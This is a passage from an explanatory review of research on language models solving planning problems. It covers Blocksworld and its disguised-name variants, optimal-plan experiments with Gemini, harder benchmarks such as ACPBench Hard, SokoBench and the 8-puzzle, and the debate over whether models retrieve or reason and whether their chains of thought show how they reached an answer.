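The language models had no corresponding limit on computation. They ran until they finished or reached the provider's maximum output length, on data-center hardware that uses far more computing power and memory than the planners were allowed. Gemini solved 245 problems against the planner's 234, which shows that it can solve as many of these problems as a good planner can under customary limits, but not that it solves them efficiently.

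Classical planners and reasoning models also fail differently. A planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan, and any plan it does return is valid under the rules it was given. A model can return a long plan with a mistake in the middle, and the user needs a checker such as VAL to detect it. This is a minor inconvenience for problems already written in PDDL, because the checker is free and fast.

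### Shortest plans and very large towers

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp counted any valid plan as a success. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked instead at whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan, using Blocksworld problems large enough to make it fail. In most of them the goal is a single tower, and each of its blocks starts in a different tower. This makes the length of an optimal plan easy to calculate. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of block *b* at the start, it is

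$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot depth(b) + 2(|T| - 1).$$

Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does putting a goal block in its place. The minus one is there because the bottom goal block stays where it is. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16, so the shortest plan had 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

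In one series of problems, the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. LAMA began to fail or return increasingly wasteful plans at around 25 goal blocks, while Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100. The abstract describes the model as tracking the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision", which is hard to reconcile with the success rates reported later in the paper. Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems in this series and an optimal one for only 21%. When each starting tower held two goal blocks, it still solved about 58% of the problems, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

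The comparison with planners is also less favorable to Gemini than it looks, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. A second planner, which guarantees optimal plans, solved nothing in that time. In the earlier study, LAMA had 30 minutes and found a Blocksworld plan of 1,194 steps. Moreover, the problems with one goal block per tower can be solved by a simple method, which is to uncover each goal block and then stack the goal blocks in order. A model that finds this method can skip the search that a general planner needs to find a solution.

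Gemini used a fairly predictable number of reasoning tokens, about 47 for each step of the optimal plan, so a 1,000-step problem would need about 47,000. Its failures clustered among the problems that needed the most tokens, which Bohnet and colleagues took as a sign that it was reaching a limit on how much it could generate.

### Other recent models

Smaller and cheaper models have also reached high scores on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared language models working alone with a system that uses the same models to plan through PDDL, on four sets of PlanBench problems: Depots, Logistics, Mystery Blocksworld and a version of Logistics with deceptive names. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% alone, and the system made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone, with large differences between the four sets, and 91.6% with the system.

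GPT-5.4's result is unusual because the model is newer and larger than GPT-5-mini, yet it did much worse alone than with the system, which solved every problem in three of the sets and over 90% in Depots. A newer model therefore doesn't necessarily score well on planning without help.

Researchers have studied impossible problems less. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), which studies how to train models to detect unsolvable problems, includes results for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on mazes, number puzzles and mathematics. Nobody seems to have repeated the Arizona State test of impossible block goals with models of this generation, so it is unclear how far they have improved on o1-preview's 27%. The newest models with planning scores are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and both Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

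## What the failures and the later success show

The Arizona State group traced GPT-4's failures to the way language models produce text, which Kambhampati (2024) called approximate retrieval in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation of its prompt word by word, mixing patterns from its training text. It can produce new combinations, but it may also garble a text it has seen many times. On this view, GPT-4 solved some block problems because they resembled its training text, and it never searched for a plan.

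A correct answer does not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. Kambhampati compared this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has practiced on lists of interview questions. The group disguised the names to distinguish remembering from reasoning.

### The argument from renaming

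The argument has four steps:

1. New names leave a planning problem unchanged.
2. A system that works from the stated rules would therefore do equally well with the new names.
3. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones.
4. So GPT-4 was relying on familiar words and not on the rules.

GPT-4's scores fell when the objects and actions were renamed, even though renaming leaves the problem unchanged. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 wasn't working from the rules. A classical planner would do equally well under any names, but a reasoner that has limited memory and makes mistakes might not. Ordinary names remind the reader of the rules. Everyone knows that a block is hard to lift when another sits on it, but a reader of the Mystery prompt has to look up, each time, that an object must be a "province" before anyone can attack it. The Mystery words also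 suggest false rules, and the random strings are easy to miscopy.

People would presumably do worse on the disguised problems too, but nobody measured by how much. If their success rate had fallen from 78% on ordinary Blocksworld to, say, 40%, part of GPT-4's drop would look like the normal effect of confusing wording, though only a much steeper fall could account for all of it.

Another objection is that the English prompts are awkward and ambiguous, so the scores may partly reflect how the prompts were written. Valmeekam and colleagues replied that they reported the English scores because ordinary language models did worse with exact PDDL. That reply addresses the ambiguity but not the point about helpful names, and GPT-4 may have done worse with PDDL because it was trained on far less PDDL than English. The glossary experiment is better evidence, since GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the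 disguised problems when the prompt explained every term.

Some later evidence suggests that language models don't always depend on meaningful names. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write a Python program that could solve any problem in a given domain. They then replaced the meaningful names with short symbols, so that `(at dog kitchen)` became `(p2 o1 o3)`. The programs written from the symbols sometimes solved more problems than those written from the original names, whereas a model that depended on the words should have done worse. But the model had to interpret the rules only once, and the program then kept track of states. The researchers wanted more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

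Kambhampati's theory also has a weakness. He wrote that fine-tuning a model on planning problems, even if it worked, would only turn planning into another form of retrieval. On that reading, a high score on ordinary problems could never count against the theory. The disguised problems make it testable, so it is important that later models solved them.

### From retrieval to "approximate reasoning"

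After o1-preview solved more than half of the Mystery problems, Valmeekam and colleagues kept their explanation but limited it to earlier models. They wrote that those models were roughly "approximate retrievers", while o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". They guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o inside a larger system that had learned which chains of thought to pursue, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned which moves to consider. If so, o1 was a different kind of system, and the claim that language models can't plan could still be true.

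DeepSeek R1 made this position hard to defend. It nearly matched o1-preview on ordinary Blocksworld, and the group's later work describes such models as large language models with extra training. The general claim that language models can't plan is therefore false, but it can still roughly hold for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.1, one such model, solved none of the disguised competition problems, although Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 37.8% on Mystery Blocksworld with extra help.

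### What the chains of thought show

The group then asked whether a model's chain of thought is a record of how it reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argued that it is not in *Position*, which they published at the ICML conference in 2026. They called it beyond dispute that writing intermediate tokens improves performance, but they objected to treating those tokens as thoughts that a user can read to learn why the model gave its answer.

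Kambhampati and colleagues described the training as compiling the checker's signal into the model, which then needs the outside check less often. Since the training usually rewards only the final answer, the steps before it don't have to be correct. The intermediate text may help the model reach the answer without being a valid argument for it. For example, DeepSeek had presented an "aha" in R1's output as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that the only difference between the model just before and just after the "aha" is one more word in its input.

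An experiment with a board game supports part of this, since the models wrote out replies and counter-replies but mostly did not act on them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play a version of four-in-a-row against one another. For the 14 models whose full chains of thought were available, they extracted every sequence of future moves the model had written out and tested which parts predicted the move it made. For every model they fitted, a formula that used only the position after the model's own next move predicted better than one that used the whole sequence. When only one of the two formulas was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

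Writing more still helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium with the same weights. But a player can choose a decent move in four-in-a-row without looking far ahead, whereas a long Blocksworld plan fails if any step is impossible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models write long valid plans.

Bohnet and colleagues think that Gemini 3 Pro does this by simulating the plan step by step. Their evidence is that summaries of its reasoning list the blocks above each goal block in order, and that it uses a steady number of reasoning tokens per step. The steady number is weak evidence, because a model that only drafted a plan and reread it would also write more for a longer plan. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that the model was repeating a fixed pattern.

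They also rewrote the block problems as graph problems, with nodes to detach and reattach instead of blocks to move. Gemini still found optimal solutions to some large problems, but it began to fail intermittently at around 90 goal blocks, earlier than in the ordinary version, and failed consistently beyond 150. This rewriting hides the original problem more than new names do, but terms like "leaf" and "root" still have helpful associations from computing.

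### Recognizing a disguised domain

A model could also recognize a disguised domain. If Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that a set of random strings described Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, it could use whatever it had learned about Sokoban in training. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, checked Gemini's chains of thought for this and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure and never identified the other four.

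The table adds up their results for each group of domains. Each group has 180 problems, and each cell gives two numbers: problems solved with ordinary names, then problems solved with disguised names.

| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini recognized: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Gemini did not recognize: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

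Gemini lost seven problems in each group. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost far more in the domains it failed to recognize. Recognition alone therefore can't explain how it solved 134 of those problems.

Recognizing a domain may still have helped. GPT-5 lost 41% of its coverage in the first group of domains and 17% in the second, and R1 lost 76% and 24%. Removing the names evidently does more harm in the first group (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), and Gemini may have avoided most of that harm because it recognized those domains. The published check covers only Gemini, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 or R1 recognized any.

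Gemini may also have recognized Childsnack even though Corrêa and colleagues never saw it do so. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Google's public interface provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues may have read such summaries. If Kambhampati and colleagues are right about chains of thought, even the full text might not show that Gemini had recognized it.

### Weaknesses that remain

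Other tests from 2025 and 2026 found reasoning models failing at tasks that look easier than the competition problems. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, ICLR 2026) splits planning into smaller questions that a model has to answer without a list of choices. All but a few of the models tested scored below 65%. They did poorly even at listing the actions that are possible in a given state. A model that does poorly on this question may still plan well, because a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, while the question requires every possible action.

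In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the same questions to examine whether planning is one ability or several, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families with up to 27 billion parameters. These are some of the scores for Qwen3.5-27B with a chain of thought.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Check a given plan | 93.1% |
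| Work out what an action changes | 76.2% |
| Reason about which facts can ever become true | 56.9% |
| Find a fact that every plan must make true on the way | 53.8% |
| List the actions possible now | 39.2% |
| Reason about which actions can ever become possible | 6.9% |

The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities. In it, the probability that language model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

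$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where θ stands for the model's two abilities, *b* for the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Huang and colleagues interpreted the first ability as following individual actions and their effects, and the second as reasoning about everything that can be reached from a state. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first and left the second almost flat.

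When the researchers gave Qwen a complete and correct list of what was reachable, its score on reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the wrong problem. Qwen had more difficulty producing the list than using it. This may be related to o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals. A solver can show that a goal is reachable by finding one sequence of actions that achieves it, but has to rule out every sequence to show that it is unreachable. Huang and colleagues did not test much larger commercial models, which they noted might behave differently.

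*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) reduced the puzzle Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box between the player and the goal, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B became unreliable once this took more than about 25 moves, and they almost always failed in the longest corridors.

The likely cause of the decline is miscounting. The models received the corridor as a row of typed characters and had to give exactly the right number of moves. The chance of a miscount grows with the length of the corridor, just as the chance of a wrong step grows with the length of a plan. GPT-5-mini did only modestly better when it could call a conventional planner, because it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. In the preprint's abstract, Monti and colleagues described a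 fundamental constraint on planning ahead. In the journal version's abstract, they instead attributed the decline to errors that build up and that the model cannot undo, which fits the evidence better.

Failures on the 8-puzzle are harder to explain away because the puzzle is so small. Eight numbered tiles have to slide into order on a board of nine squares, and no position needs more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested four models on 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% in one attempt. It reached 68% when given up to three more attempts, along with a description of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions then averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

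Schepanowski and Ling also had the models choose one move at a time from a list of valid moves, and no model solved any puzzles. They took this as a sign of weak planning even when a program tracks the board and lists the valid moves. But each request contained only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move. The model had to plan afresh at each move, and it could not see which earlier boards to avoid, although returning to one ended the attempt. The 30% figure is therefore the fairer measure of the models' planning.

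### Long plans and hard plans

GPT-5 also wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, the elevator domain, and the leading models in the study by Corrêa and colleagues produced several plans of more than 200 steps. The contrast with SokoBench is partly because GPT-5-mini and R1 are weaker than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The form of the problem also matters. PDDL gives every object and location its own name, so the model doesn't have to count blank squares.

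More importantly, a long plan can be easy to find, as it is in Miconic. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This method always works and needs no search, though the model must carry it out carefully. In sliding-tile and box-pushing puzzles, by contrast, one move can spoil what earlier moves achieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, which has a repetitive solution, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the best planner solved 22.

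The same distinction explains the results on optimal plans. Clearing the whole table gives a valid plan but often wastes moves. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan less often when each starting tower held two goal blocks, because uncovering the goal blocks one by one was no longer the most efficient approach. Bohnet and colleagues concluded that the model had fallen back on a less efficient method. Corrêa and colleagues did not test for shortest plans and considered classical planners still decisively better at finding them.

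### A flat record and a new training method

In the Arizona State group's tests, o1-preview scored 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld in the autumn of 2024, after about two years in which new models had scored under 5%. Extrapolating from those earlier scores would not have predicted the jump.

The earlier models came from different companies and varied greatly in size, but their developers had trained them in broadly the same way, first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. The flat scores were good evidence that more training of this kind would not solve the disguised problems. But none of those models had gone through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers at the scale of o1, so the scores did not show what that training could do. Kambhampati's argument had the same limit, because he reasoned from how developers trained language models in 2024.

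The benchmark's automatic checking made the early failures clear, but it was also a warning sign that they might not last. Developers need the same kind of checking to reward a model for correct answers during training. OpenAI never disclosed whether it used planning problems to train o1, but a long run of failures can end abruptly on a task whose answers are easy to check reliably.

This applies to several of the weaknesses that researchers found in 2025 and 2026. A short program can check a solution to a corridor problem or an 8-puzzle, and ACPBench Hard comes with a checker for every task. Optimal planning is less convenient to train on because the checker needs the optimal cost to confirm that a plan is the shortest possible, and a planner that guarantees optimal plans may not finish on large problems.
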